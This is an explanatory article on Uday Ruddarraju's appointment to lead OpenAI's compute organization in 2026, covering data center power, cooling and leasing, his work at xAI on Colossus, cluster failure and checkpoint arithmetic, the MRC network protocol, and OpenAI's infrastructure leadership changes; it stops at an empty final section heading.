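# Uday Ruddarraju's appointment as head of OpenAI's compute organization, October 2026

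## What OpenAI's compute organization does

On 14 October 2026, Sachin Katti, who ran infrastructure at OpenAI, said he was leaving. OpenAI put its whole compute organization, including data centers, under Uday Ruddarraju (spelled "Ruddaraju" in some reports), who had been its chief technology officer for compute since July. Katti set 15 November as his last day and agreed to stay on as an adviser.

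According to Constantin's *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation to a former xAI executive* (2026), Bloomberg reported the change that day. Ruddarraju had joined OpenAI in July 2025 from xAI, which Elon Musk founded to build the Grok models. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in 2026 (Kumar, 2026, *Sachin Katti leaving OpenAI "to build something new"*). xAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis is one of the two largest AI data centers that the research group Epoch AI tracks.

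The compute organization plans, obtains and operates the computing capacity that OpenAI's models depend on. OpenAI's recruiting notice *Industrial Compute* lists the organization's fields of work, including distributed software, power, cooling, networking, manufacturing, supply chain and data center delivery. People who deal with electric utilities therefore work in the same part of the company as people who write scheduling software.

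Much of the new capacity belongs to Stargate, the data center program that OpenAI announced in January 2025 with the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. The partners planned to spend $500 billion over four years on 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. By April 2026, Stargate had seven US sites with more than 9 gigawatts planned, but only the one in Abilene, Texas, was running, at about 0.6 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

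### Training and inference

Compute here means the processing capacity used to train AI models and run them for users. Most of it comes from GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia makes most of them.

To train a model, GPUs process an enormous body of text and other data, compare the model's output with a target, and slightly adjust billions of the model's internal numbers after each comparison. A large training run is a single job spread over thousands of chips, which have to exchange results before each new step can begin. Engineers therefore connect the chips into a cluster with a very fast network, and one slow or broken machine can hold up all the others. Constantin writes that xAI trained Grok 3 across 100,000 GPUs.

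Inference means running the finished model to answer users. Each request needs only a small group of GPUs for a short time and doesn't depend on other requests, so a company can spread the work over many sites. Answers must be fast and cheap to produce, and the load rises and falls with users' daily activity. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that training, high-volume inference and always-on agents place different demands on chips, software, networks, power and response time. OpenAI has designed its own inference chip, Jalapeño.

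An AI company needs both training and inference, because its models fall behind if it stops training them, and it has to ration or slow down its main source of revenue if it runs short of inference capacity. OpenAI uses one fleet of GPUs to serve ChatGPT and outside developers and to support the training of its next models, according to its *Technical Program Manager, Compute Infrastructure*. GPUs assigned to researchers are therefore unavailable to customers that day.

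### From the power supply to the finished job

OpenAI does not publish a chart of its compute organization. Its job postings are the most detailed public description of who does what, though they describe tasks better than who reports to whom. The team names also overlap, with some postings using "Compute" and others "Industrial Compute".

Securing power often takes the longest. A large site draws electricity from the public grid, on-site generators, or both, and a grid connection requires an application to the local utility. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More Than Its Competitors'*, the wait for a connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven, and Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests altogether. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will therefore burn natural gas on site. OpenAI has a Power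 Execution team for this work. According to the company's *Energy Regulatory Lead* posting, the team deals with utilities, grid operators and regulators over connections and tariffs, and handles power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts to buy a generator's output. In August 2026 OpenAI also advertised for someone to hedge its electricity costs against price swings, a job that an airline or an aluminium smelter usually posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is hiring a power trader*.

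One team handles the buildings from site selection through construction, including hiring the contractors, according to OpenAI's *Data Center Design Engineer, Electrical* job posting. A Data Center Engineering team writes the reference designs and technical requirements for the sites. Its electrical engineers work out how power gets from the utility's line through transformers, switchgear and backup batteries to the racks that hold the servers, according to OpenAI's *Data Center Infrastructure Electrical Engineer* posting.

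Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. Racks of current GPUs are too dense for fans alone to cool, so liquid has to carry the heat away from the chips. Mechanical engineers on the same Data Center Engineering team design the cooling systems. Epoch AI found that at least six of the seven Stargate sites will use closed-loop cooling, which reuses its water instead of evaporating it but takes more electricity to run.

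Before a data center goes into service, a commissioning team tests each piece of equipment, then tests the power, cooling and controls together. On the campuses that OpenAI builds itself, OpenAI staff lead the tests and outside firms supply most of the field engineers, according to the company's *Commissioning Project Lead, Data Center Delivery* job posting.

The servers and the network come next. One team schedules the delivery of racks, cables, storage and optical parts, has them installed and checked, and connects the site to OpenAI's other sites and to the cloud companies. OpenAI's *CPU/Storage/PoP-WAN Program Manager* posting describes the aim as turning contracted capacity into "schedulable production clusters", meaning clusters that software can assign work to. An Infrastructure Operations group then looks after the facilities, hardware and network and deals with breakdowns.

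The last part of the work is the software that runs jobs on the machines. To train a model, a researcher submits a job. The scheduler checks the request against the team's quota, finds enough free GPUs, and starts the program on them. Other software copies the model's files to the machines fast enough that expensive chips do not sit idle. According to OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Fleet Infrastructure* posting, its fleet team builds these systems and runs them on Kubernetes, a widely used open-source program for managing large numbers of machines. For inference, the job is a copy of the model that stays running and handles users' requests as they arrive.

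A delay anywhere along this chain delays every later step. When a developer hands over a finished building, for instance, the tenant may still have months of installation ahead. OpenAI's Capacity Systems team tracks what the company has "contracted, delivered, healthy, allocated" and put to use. OpenAI's *Capacity Systems Software Engineer* posting says the team is still replacing spreadsheets. Announcements nearly always give the contracted figure rather than the amount in use.

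### Why the unit is the gigawatt

Electrical supply is a better measure of a data center than a count of chips, because each generation of GPU does more work than the last and a site may house several generations in its lifetime. The supply changes much less, and it limits how many chips of any kind can run there. It is also the measure used by utilities and in permits and construction contracts. A gigawatt is one billion watts. San Diego draws about 0.8 gigawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

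If each GPU takes 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, one gigawatt (a million kilowatts) can power about 500,000 to 670,000 GPUs.

For the chips that OpenAI now uses, that assumption is too low. Epoch AI works with three multipliers, which it takes largely from Nvidia's GB200 systems. A server draws 1.53 times as much as its GPUs alone, the switches and other computing equipment raise that by a factor of 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses raise it by a further 1.4:

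1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 2.44

The GPUs in these systems are rated at 1.2 kilowatts, so each needs about 2.9 kilowatts at the site's boundary. The developer of the Abilene site says each building there holds 50,000 GPUs, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts each building at 147 megawatts (thousandths of a gigawatt), which also comes to 2.9 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, one gigawatt runs about 340,000 GPUs, not 500,000 or more. The 147-megawatt figure is a judgment based on six estimates between 139 and 190 megawatts, but even the lowest gives 2.8 kilowatts per GPU.

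Companies use "gigawatt" to describe either facility power, which covers everything on the site, or IT power, which covers only the computing equipment. They do not always say which figure they are giving. On 1 November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* page put the campus at 824 megawatts of IT power. With eight buildings and 400,000 GPUs, that is about 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, or some 485,000 GPUs per gigawatt, so the old rule of two kilowatts per GPU is nearly right for IT power, which excludes cooling. The developer of another Stargate site in Texas reports 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 gigawatts of facility power.

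### Building, leasing and renting

OpenAI can get this capacity by developing a site itself, leasing a whole facility from its owner, or renting servers that a cloud company runs in its own facility. The table shows the usual division of duties, though contracts vary a good deal.

| | Building | Leasing | Renting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the land and power | OpenAI | The developer, though the tenant may pay the power bills | The cloud company or its landlord |
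| Who borrows the money | OpenAI, or a project company that it sets up with investors | The developer for the building; the tenant or a partner for the chips | The cloud company for the chips, and it or its landlord for the building |
| How long it takes | Two to more than three years of construction, plus any wait for power | Months if the building is nearly ready; otherwise as long as the developer needs to build | Days or weeks for spare servers; a year or more if the provider must build first |
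| Who bears the loss if demand falls short | OpenAI and its investors | OpenAI until the lease ends, on the building and on any chips it bought; the owner afterwards | OpenAI for the capacity it has committed to buy; the cloud company for the rest |

According to Epoch AI, work at Stargate's Abilene site began in the second quarter of 2024, with completion due in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's dates put several later Stargate sites on schedules of about three years.

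How much borrowing a company avoids by renting a data center depends mainly on whether it rents the chips too. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the facility, land and utility works. A tenant that supplies its own chips therefore avoids less than a third of the up-front cost. Renting the chips as well avoids all of it, but the cloud company has to recover the same money, plus a profit, through its prices.

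Chips are also the part that loses value fastest if customers do not come. A ten-year-old building can be leased to another tenant, but a GPU of that age is probably worth little. Whoever owns the servers takes the risk that they won't last as long as expected. In a separate model, Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year in total, rising to $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falling to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

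Even if demand is strong, the money a builder has already put into a site earns nothing while the grid connection is late. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms its data centre chief left as it pivots to leasing* makes this point about OpenAI's own program. Leasing a facility that already has power avoids this risk but costs more.

A lease also doesn't settle what happens if the tenant cannot pay. A developer borrows against the rent it expects, so its lenders care a great deal about OpenAI's finances and may ask for a payment guarantee, a third party's promise to cover the rent or power bills. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio, according to an Axios report that Constantin cites. Nvidia, which sells the chips, would therefore bear part of the loss from a shortfall there.

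Stargate does not fit neatly into one column of the table. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe put up the buildings, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. In 2025 OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was working with Oracle on the supercomputer's design and delivery, but that Oracle was in charge of sourcing and operating it, according to Data Center Dynamics. In the table's terms, OpenAI is renting even at Stargate's flagship site. It also rents outside Stargate. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists, for example, a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business. The campuses OpenAI builds itself are near Savannah, Georgia, and in the Abilene area.

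Friar writes that OpenAI works with partners where that is faster, and builds where designing the parts together brings "a meaningful advantage". This rule gives the company wide discretion. In August 2026, the month she published it, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was reviving projects to lease entire facilities.

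## Ruddarraju's career up to July 2026

Ruddarraju worked on server and cloud software for about eleven years, at an online marketplace and a stock-trading company, before he joined xAI in June 2024. Press accounts of him are based largely on his LinkedIn profile and on two posts, from July 2025, when he left xAI, and July 2026, when OpenAI promoted him. They give his employers, titles and dates clearly enough, but very little about what he himself designed or decided.

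### From Hyderabad to Robinhood

He studied computer science at the Chaitanya Bharathi Institute of Technology in Hyderabad and moved to the United States in 2011 for a master's degree at the University of Minnesota, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Hyderabad’s Ruddarraju from CBIT is OpenAI Compute CTO* (2026). Outlook Business' *Who Is Uday Ruddaraju?* reports that he interned at Amazon's cloud business before the move.

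He worked at eBay from 2013 to 2018. Kumar (2026), in *OpenAl elevates Uday Ruddaraju to CTO*, describes his jobs there as software engineering on cloud systems and platforms. In May 2017, he spoke at a Boston conference on OpenStack, free software that companies use to run private clouds. OpenStack (2017) listed him as "Member of Technical Staff in Cloud", an engineering rank rather than a management one.

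His talk was almost certainly *Declarative, Cloud Native Fleet Management of Kubernetes clusters and beyond at eBay* (2017). OpenStack's listing doesn't name the speakers, but one of its two biographies matches his. The talk was about Tess Master, the program eBay used to manage the machines underneath Kubernetes. "Declarative" means that engineers write down the state they want, say 200 servers in one data center with the same software version, instead of sending the machines a series of commands. A program keeps comparing that description with the real machines and corrects any difference. Tess Master extended this method from applications to networks and hardware, across several data centers and cloud providers. OpenAI's fleet team also builds on Kubernetes, so this early work is related to his present job.

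He then spent nearly six years at Robinhood, which runs a stock-trading app. According to Morris's *OpenAI Promotes Compute Infrastructure Leader to CTO Role*, he started as a staff software engineer, became a principal engineer, and finished as senior director of engineering and head of infrastructure. Neither Morris nor Kumar describes the systems he ran there or the size of his staff.

Websites like eBay and Robinhood handle enormous numbers of small, separate requests. If a server fails, another takes over its share and few customers notice. Serving a finished AI model is a similar problem. At xAI, Ruddarraju had to take on training models, which is different because all the machines work on the same job.

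### Colossus

In June 2024 Ruddarraju became head of infrastructure engineering at both xAI and X, Musk's social network. He reported to Musk, according to his farewell post, which News India Times quoted in *xAI’s head of Infrastructure Engineering resigns; joins OpenAI*.

By then xAI was already building Colossus, its training cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Fortune (2024), Musk announced over the Labor Day weekend of 2024 that 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs were online and that the job had taken 122 days "from start to finish". That puts the start around the beginning of May, at least a month before Ruddarraju arrived. Others had also set the target before he came, since he wrote in his post that when he joined he thought everyone was "absolutely nuts" for expecting to deploy 100,000 GPUs in four months, "especially without a fully functioning site".

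The 122-day figure comes from interested parties. StorageReview credits the feat to xAI and Nvidia, which supplied the chips and the network. Kennedy repeats the figure in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, a tour of the building. The server maker Supermicro paid for the tour, as Kennedy discloses. The tour does show that the machines existed.

xAI saved much of the time by not putting up a building. Quotes for new construction ran to 18 to 24 months, so the company took over an abandoned Electrolux appliance factory, as Buntz (2025), in *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI ‘Colossus’*, recounts from a livestream by Musk and senior staff. The factory had plenty of floor space but only 15 megawatts of power. Colossus would eventually draw an estimated 250 megawatts for 200,000 GPUs, or 1.25 kilowatts for each GPU. At that rate the original supply could have run about 12,000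 of them. xAI leased generators to make up the difference, along with about a quarter of all the mobile cooling capacity in the United States, and installed its own liquid-cooling system.

xAI had to manage swings in power demand as well as get enough power. In a training run, thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time and then all wait for data from one another, so the site's demand can rise and fall sharply. To smooth the load, xAI installed Tesla Megapacks, container-sized batteries that charge when demand falls and discharge when it rises. They add nothing to the total supply. OpenAI has a similar problem. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at OpenAI and four other companies, mentions that large training jobs have to start slowly to avoid destabilizing the power grid.

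xAI used Nvidia's Spectrum-X for the network. Spectrum-X is a form of Ethernet that supports remote direct memory access, which lets one machine write directly to another's memory without passing every piece of data through the other machine's main processor. StorageReview reports that training began within 19 days of the first rack's installation, so the building, power and cooling must have taken most of the four months.

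After that, xAI doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in another 92 days, according to its *Our gigafactory of compute*. The two phases add up to 214 days, but xAI also counts 276 days from groundbreaking in May 2024 to full scale in February 2025, so there may have been a two-month gap between them. xAI also gives two totals for the H100s in the cluster, 200,000 and 180,000. By the time Ruddarraju left in July 2025, the press usually put the cluster at more than 200,000 GPUs, as in NDTV's *Elon, His Teams Are*.

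Ruddarraju was also at xAI for the first four months of its next project, Colossus 2, though the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis does not connect him with it. According to the firm, xAI bought a warehouse for the site on 7 March 2025 and had about 200 megawatts of cooling in place by 22 August. SemiAnalysis estimated that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to do what xAI did there in six.

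### The Grok 3 training run

xAI trained Grok 2 on about 8,000 GPUs. For Grok 3 it used 100,000, roughly twelve times as many. Buntz associates Grok 3 with the full 200,000-GPU cluster, which is probably true only of the last stage. xAI dates the full cluster to February 2025, the month in which it presented Grok 3, so most of the main training must have taken place on fewer machines.

Engineers usually divide a training run of this size in several ways at once. They give each group of GPUs a complete copy of the model and a different portion of the training data, and the groups average their calculated adjustments after each step. Since a large model does not fit on one GPU, engineers also split each copy within its group, either by putting successive layers on different GPUs or by sharing the arithmetic of a single layer among several. Each division requires the GPUs to exchange data, and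 a step cannot finish until the slowest exchange is complete.

After the main training run, xAI began what it called continuous daily improvement. It used smaller models to generate synthetic training data and adjusted Grok 3 in short bursts of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training favors the answers that score well. These bursts use parts of the cluster briefly, so the software that assigns machines has to restart and rearrange jobs quickly.

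At the launch, Musk and his colleagues described some of the faults. Servers had mismatched BIOS firmware, the built-in software that starts a computer, and Musk recalled investigating one mismatch at 4:20 a.m. Staff unplugged network cables one by one to find which were making the system unstable. Cosmic rays occasionally flipped a bit in a chip. Jimmy Ba of xAI called the work "a battle against entropy" and warned that one flipped transistor could disrupt a run on 100,000 GPUs.

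None of these stories mentions Ruddarraju. News India Times credits him with a "pivotal role" in Colossus and NDTV calls him "instrumental", but neither gives an example of his work. On his LinkedIn profile, he says he contributed to building Colossus and training Grok 3, according to South First's *Hyderabad-born techie Uday Ruddarraju named new CTO of OpenAI Compute* (2026). In his farewell post, he thanked the infrastructure and research teams and said he had played "a small part". He led the infrastructure engineers through most of the first build, the doubling and the Grok 3 run. He did not choose the site or set the four-month deadline, and no published account credits him with a particular design or repair.

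### Why a large cluster keeps stopping

A company that buys ten times as many GPUs does not get ten times as much training done, mainly because of failures and delays.

OpenAI has published one useful rate. During training it has seen "multiple link flaps each minute", according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026). A flap is a network link that drops out briefly and comes back. Two a minute, the lowest number that "multiple" allows, makes 2,880 a day. OpenAI adds that a conventional network can need seconds, or even tens of seconds, to find routes around a broken link. If each flap held up the whole job for ten seconds, the lost time would be

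2 flaps per minute × 10 seconds = 20 seconds in every minute

or a third of the cluster's working time. At 30 seconds per flap, the job would make no progress at all.

Broken machines cause longer stops. Suppose that one GPU, together with its share of the server, cables and power supply, brings down the job once in five years on average. That is an assumption for the sake of the example, not a measurement from xAI or OpenAI, and it sounds fairly reliable. Five years is 43,800 hours. With 100,000 GPUs in one job, the average time between failures is

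43,800 hours ÷ 100,000 = 0.438 hours, or about 26 minutes

| GPUs in the job | Average time between failures | Failures per day | Chance of an hour without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (Grok 2) | 5.5 hours | 4 | 83% |
| 100,000 (Grok 3) | 26 minutes | 55 | 10% |
| 200,000 (all of Colossus, February 2025) | 13 minutes | 110 | 1% |

The calculation treats failures as independent and equally likely at all times. In practice, a power or cooling fault can take out many servers at once, and new equipment tends to fail more often in its first weeks. Both would have mattered at Colossus, where nearly everything was new.

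Delays multiply in the same way even when nothing breaks. A single training step can involve many millions of data transfers, according to OpenAI. If one transfer in a million arrives late, nearly every step has at least one late transfer, and all the other GPUs wait for it. Average network speed is therefore a rather poor predictor of how fast a training job will run.

### Checkpoints and spare machines

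A job that lost all its work every 26 minutes would never finish, so operators usually save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's internal numbers and everything else needed to resume. After a failure, they replace the broken machine, load the last checkpoint on all the machines, and redo the work done since it was saved. xAI lists more than half an exabyte (500 million gigabytes) of storage at Colossus for training data and checkpoints.

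Choosing how often to save is a trade-off. Frequent checkpoints take time from training, while rare ones leave more work to repeat. If saving takes *c* minutes, the interval between checkpoints is *T*, a restart takes *r*, and failures come every *M* minutes on average, then roughly

share of time lost = *c*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*) + *r*/*M*

The middle term is there because a failure falls, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. The sum is smallest when *T* = √(2*cM*).

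If saving takes 20 seconds and restarting takes three minutes, which are again assumptions, then with 8,000 GPUs it is best to save about every 15 minutes, and the job loses roughly 5% of its time. With 100,000 GPUs, the job has to save every four minutes and still loses about 27%. With 200,000 GPUs, the loss is around 45%, although the formula is only a rough guide when failures are that frequent. Under these assumptions, doubling the cluster from 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs increases the useful work by only about half.

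The example also shows three ways engineers can reduce lost time. They can save the model faster, for instance by copying it first to the memory of other servers and then writing it to disk in the background. They can restart the job faster, which helps most on the largest clusters. They can also prevent faults from stopping the job.

The operators keep some tested servers spare so that the scheduler can replace a failed one and restart the job without waiting for a repair. These spares cost comparatively little. If each of the 55 daily failures took an eight-GPU server out of service for two days, 110 servers, or 880 of the 100,000 GPUs, would be under repair at any time. Keeping fewer than 1% of the machines spare would be enough for an average day, though an operator would want more in case several racks failed together.

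Flipped bits are harder to deal with, because a server can return a wrong number and keep running with no sign of a fault. If the error gets into the shared averages, it spreads to every copy of the model, and the next checkpoint preserves it. Operators therefore watch for sudden jumps in the training results, keep older checkpoints to restore, and retest suspect machines.

### The move to OpenAI

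Ruddarraju's last day at xAI was 7 July 2025. The next day, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, told staff that Ruddarraju and three other engineers were joining the company's scaling team. WIRED first reported the news, and The Tribune carried the news agency ANI's account in *OpenAI snaps up top talent from Tesla, xAI, and Meta*. The other three were David Lau, formerly vice president of software engineering at Tesla, Mike Dalton, an infrastructure engineer from xAI, and Angela Fan, an AI researcher from Meta. Dalton had also worked at Robinhood, Ruddarraju's employer before xAI.

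Ruddarraju's title at OpenAI was head of compute and infrastructure, and NDTV reported that he and Dalton would probably work on Stargate. His previous employer, xAI, had fitted out and run its own site in Memphis. OpenAI depended mostly on buildings and servers that belonged to other companies, so a fault in a training run might lie in equipment that OpenAI did not own.

Ruddarraju described his first year in a LinkedIn post of July 2026, which Outlook Business quotes at length. He wrote that the compute team had worked "to bring capacity online quickly and reliably" and had built the computing, network, storage and machine-learning systems needed to train models such as GPT-5.6. He gave no figures for the capacity and named no sites.

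### A network that works around its own faults

OpenAI has published details of one part of its work on clusters. On 5 May 2026 it released Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), a set of rules for moving data between GPUs that it had developed with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. It published the specification through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. A second paper, *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (2026), followed in June.

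Computers send data over a network in small packets. The older protocols in AI clusters usually send all the packets of one transfer along the same path so that they arrive in order. As a result, several transfers may share one link while other links are idle, and a transfer stops if a link on its path breaks.

MRC goes with a different layout of the network. Each GPU normally has a network card that sends 800 gigabits a second over one connection. OpenAI splits this into smaller connections, for example eight of 100 gigabits, each to a different switch (the device that passes packets on towards their destination). The result is eight parallel networks, which the engineers call planes. The same switch hardware that handles 64 connections at full speed can handle 512 at an eighth of the speed, and this greatly increases how many GPUs a simple network can join:

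- With 64 connections per switch, three layers of switches can join 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 GPUs.
- With 512 connections per switch, two layers can join 512 × 256 = 131,072 GPUs.

Araujo and colleagues calculate that the two-layer design needs two-thirds as many optical parts and three-fifths as many switches as the three-layer one. If one link between the two layers fails, a server loses about 0.4% of its capacity in a plane, compared with 3% in the conventional layout.

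The sending card then spreads each transfer over all the planes, typically using 128 to 256 paths and changing path with every packet. Each packet carries the memory address where its contents belong, so the receiving card can store packets in whatever order they arrive. When a link gets crowded, the switch marks the packets passing through. The receiver reports the marks to the sender, which avoids that path for a while.

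If a packet is lost, the sender immediately stops using its path and resends the packet by another one. It also sends test packets along the abandoned path and returns to it once enough of them get through. A packet can also be lost on a working path because too many senders are writing to the same destination. A switch that runs out of room therefore removes the packet's contents and forwards only its header, so the receiver can request the data again at once and the sender does not treat the congestion as a broken link. Reacting to a failed path takes a few tens of microseconds, compared with the seconds or tens of seconds that OpenAI gives for a conventional network.

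OpenAI's engineers also turned off the switches' usual ability to work out new routes. Araujo and colleagues explain that the network cards would avoid a fault first, and then the switches would change the routes and upset the new balance. Under MRC, the sender writes the list of switches into the packet's address and the switches follow fixed tables, so engineers know exactly which cables each packet used. A monitoring program on every server uses the same fixed routes to test every link in the network each millisecond, so staff can find a faulty cable even when no job is running.

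Araujo and colleagues report several incidents from real training jobs. In a run on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical part repeatedly cut four links, three of them to servers in the job. The job ran about 25% slower for a minute and then recovered without a restart. In a run on 75,000 GPUs, four switches in the upper layer needed a reboot. One of them had stopped forwarding packets, which affected about a quarter of the connections and lost about 580,000 packets. The job slowed only briefly. Most link flaps between the two layers of switches have so little effect that repairing those links is now a low priority.

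These incidents are good evidence that MRC works at full scale, but weaker evidence of how much better it is than the older protocol, because OpenAI had no large cluster on which to compare the two. The side-by-side test used only 64 GPUs. With a single connection, the older protocol generally reached about half the possible speed on large messages because transfers collided. With 16 connections, it came closer to MRC's speed but was still slower. When the engineers deliberately dropped 1% of the packets, the older protocol was close to unusable, and MRC reached only about a third of the intended speed. The engineers who ran these tests also designed MRC, and some of them work for companies that sell the cards and switches.

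Even with MRC, a job cannot continue if the optical part on a network card fails, because the card loses all its planes at once. MRC also does not help when GPUs break, so checkpoints and spare machines are still necessary. If network faults caused a fifth of the 55 daily failures in the earlier example, eliminating them all would lengthen the average time between failures from 26 minutes to 33. Araujo and colleagues do not say what the real share is.

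MRC now runs on all of OpenAI's largest clusters of Nvidia GB200 chips, including the one at Abilene, and in Microsoft's Fairwater data centers. Ruddarraju is not an author of the May paper, but Araujo and colleagues thank him in it, along with more than a hundred other people, including Brockman. OpenAI writes that its scaling team and the partners had worked on the protocol for two years, so the work began around the spring of 2024. Ruddarraju did not start the project, since he joined the scaling team more than a year later, but he may well have had a large part in putting MRC into service.

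### Promotion to CTO, Compute

Ruddarraju announced on LinkedIn in July 2026 that he was becoming OpenAI's chief technology officer for compute. Kulkarni reported it on 19 July in *OpenAI Appoints Indian-Origin Uday Ruddaraju As CTO, Compute* (2026), and other Indian and Indian-American outlets followed over the next few days.

His post is also the main source on what the new job involved. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to build "the world's largest compute footprint", and that there was much to do in distributed systems, hardware, manufacturing and data center construction, including civil, mechanical and electrical engineering. He was also hiring. Kumar reported that Ruddarraju had been personally assigned to build the world's largest compute infrastructure, though Ruddarraju had described this as the company's aim. Morris described the job more narrowly, writing that Ruddarraju would oversee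 compute strategy and the infrastructure for developing and training models.

Outlook Business described data center operations as part of the job. That was premature, because Katti was in charge of infrastructure until October.

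## How OpenAI rearranged its infrastructure leadership, November 2025 to August 2026

In 2025, the managers in charge of OpenAI's data centers reported directly to Greg Brockman, the company's president, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*. Brockman told reporters in July 2026 that he had spent the previous year "very focused" on both computing capacity and "the model execution side", according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*.

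Peter Hoeschele was one of the first members of the Stargate team. The team was meant to help OpenAI build and run its own data centers, according to gmt8press' *OpenAI executive Peter Hoeschele leaves the company* (2026).

The trade site Data Center Dynamics (DCD) reported that Keith Heyde joined OpenAI from Meta in November 2024. At Meta he had coordinated the supply of equipment for the company's first cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the same size as the first phase of Colossus. By October 2025 he had spent ten months leading OpenAI's nationwide search for Stargate sites, according to torre.news' *This Meta alum has spent 10 months leading OpenAI's nationwide hunt* (2025).

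Chris Malone joined OpenAI as head of data centers in March 2025, four months before Ruddarraju arrived. He had worked on data centers and computer hardware at Google for almost 12 years and then spent nearly five at Meta, according to *OpenAI's Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs Amid Leadership Changes* (Oladimeji, 2026).

### Katti's arrival from Intel

Sachin Katti joined OpenAI in November 2025 after four years at Intel. He had run Intel's group for networking and edge computing (processing data close to where it is produced) since early 2023. In April 2025, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, also made him chief technology and AI officer, in charge of AI strategy, AI products and the company's research labs. CRN's *Intel AI Leader Sachin Katti Decamps To OpenAI* (2025) notes that Intel was trying to recover in the AI market after missing a $500 million sales target for its Gaudi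 AI chips in 2024.

Before Intel he had co-founded and run Kumu Networks, a wireless technology company, and he was still an adjunct professor at Stanford. He likes to say he had no real job until he went to Intel, according to Bloomberg's *The Former Academic Guiding OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout* (2026). His background was in networks and chips, and Heyde and Malone knew far more about data centers.

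Katti wrote on X that he would work on the computing infrastructure for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities similar to a person's. Brockman wrote that he looked forward to working with Katti on "designing and building our compute infrastructure".

By then, OpenAI had probably already given up on building most of its own data centers. According to gmt8press, the company dropped the plan during 2025 because it had trouble financing the data centers and because the joint venture with SoftBank and Oracle was difficult to work with. It then turned mainly to capacity from other providers, and hired Katti at the end of the year. Many reports date the change of plan to March 2026, which is when the press learned of it.

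Lenders did not want to finance enormous construction projects by a company that had yet to make a profit, according to The Deep Dive. Katti told Bloomberg that lenders were "very conservative" because they feared a cycle of boom and bust, "and understandably so".

He also gave a non-financial reason, saying of data center construction, "It's a three-year cycle. But our needs are changing every three months." A company that starts building a data center today has to settle its power supply and cooling before it knows which chips the building will hold. Renting lets a company put off some of these decisions.

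### The three groups of March 2026

In March 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had chosen new leaders for Stargate after deciding to rent more servers from large cloud companies instead of building its own data centers. The reporter, Anissa Gardizy, cited two people familiar with the changes. OpenAI had divided its computing work into three groups:

- technical design of the data centers it uses
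- commercial partnerships with cloud companies, chip firms and other suppliers
- management, on the ground, of the facilities it uses

Nick Saddock, a former data center director at Google's parent company, Alphabet, took over the facilities group. His job was to track the progress and operation of data centers that Oracle and other companies build for OpenAI, and to work with construction firms and network teams to get servers into use as soon as possible, according to iTiger's *OpenAI Appoints New Infrastructure Head Following Strategic Shift in Stargate Initiative*.

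The division suits a company that depends on other firms' buildings. A tenant still needs engineers to specify the power, cooling and network that its training jobs require, people to negotiate with suppliers, and someone at each site to notice when a supplier falls behind. It can largely do without a department that buys land and hires builders. Heyde, who had publicly championed OpenAI's own data centers, left before the reorganization, and Saddock took over.

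The leaders of the groups now reported to Katti, the head of industrial compute, who reported to Brockman. OpenAI's chip designers stayed outside this structure, and their chief, Richard Ho, also reported to Brockman.

The new layer of management was soon useful. In early April, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products and business, went on medical leave, and Brockman took over the product organization, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). Without the March changes, he would have found it hard to manage both products and several separate data center teams, though there is no evidence that OpenAI planned those changes in anticipation of Simo's leave.

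OpenAI had decided to own less than it once intended, but it did not stop building data centers. The Deep Dive's headline, which says that OpenAI had abandoned its plans for its own data centers, therefore goes too far. When OpenAI and Oracle dropped an expansion at Abilene that month, OpenAI told reporters that it was still developing more than half a dozen Stargate sites with partners. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) attributes the decision to financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Katti later oversaw the $30 billion campus in Georgia, the first that OpenAI designed and led itself, according to Constantin.

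The company's spending forecast fell during the same period, from $1.4 trillion by 2033 to about $600 billion by 2030. The second figure covers three fewer years, so the annual average fell by a smaller proportion than the total. If both forecasts are counted from the start of 2026, the average fell from $175 billion a year to about $120 billion, or by just under a third.

Another drawback of renting was that OpenAI now relied for servers on Amazon and Google, which sell AI services to some of its customers.

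### The departures of Hoeschele and his colleagues

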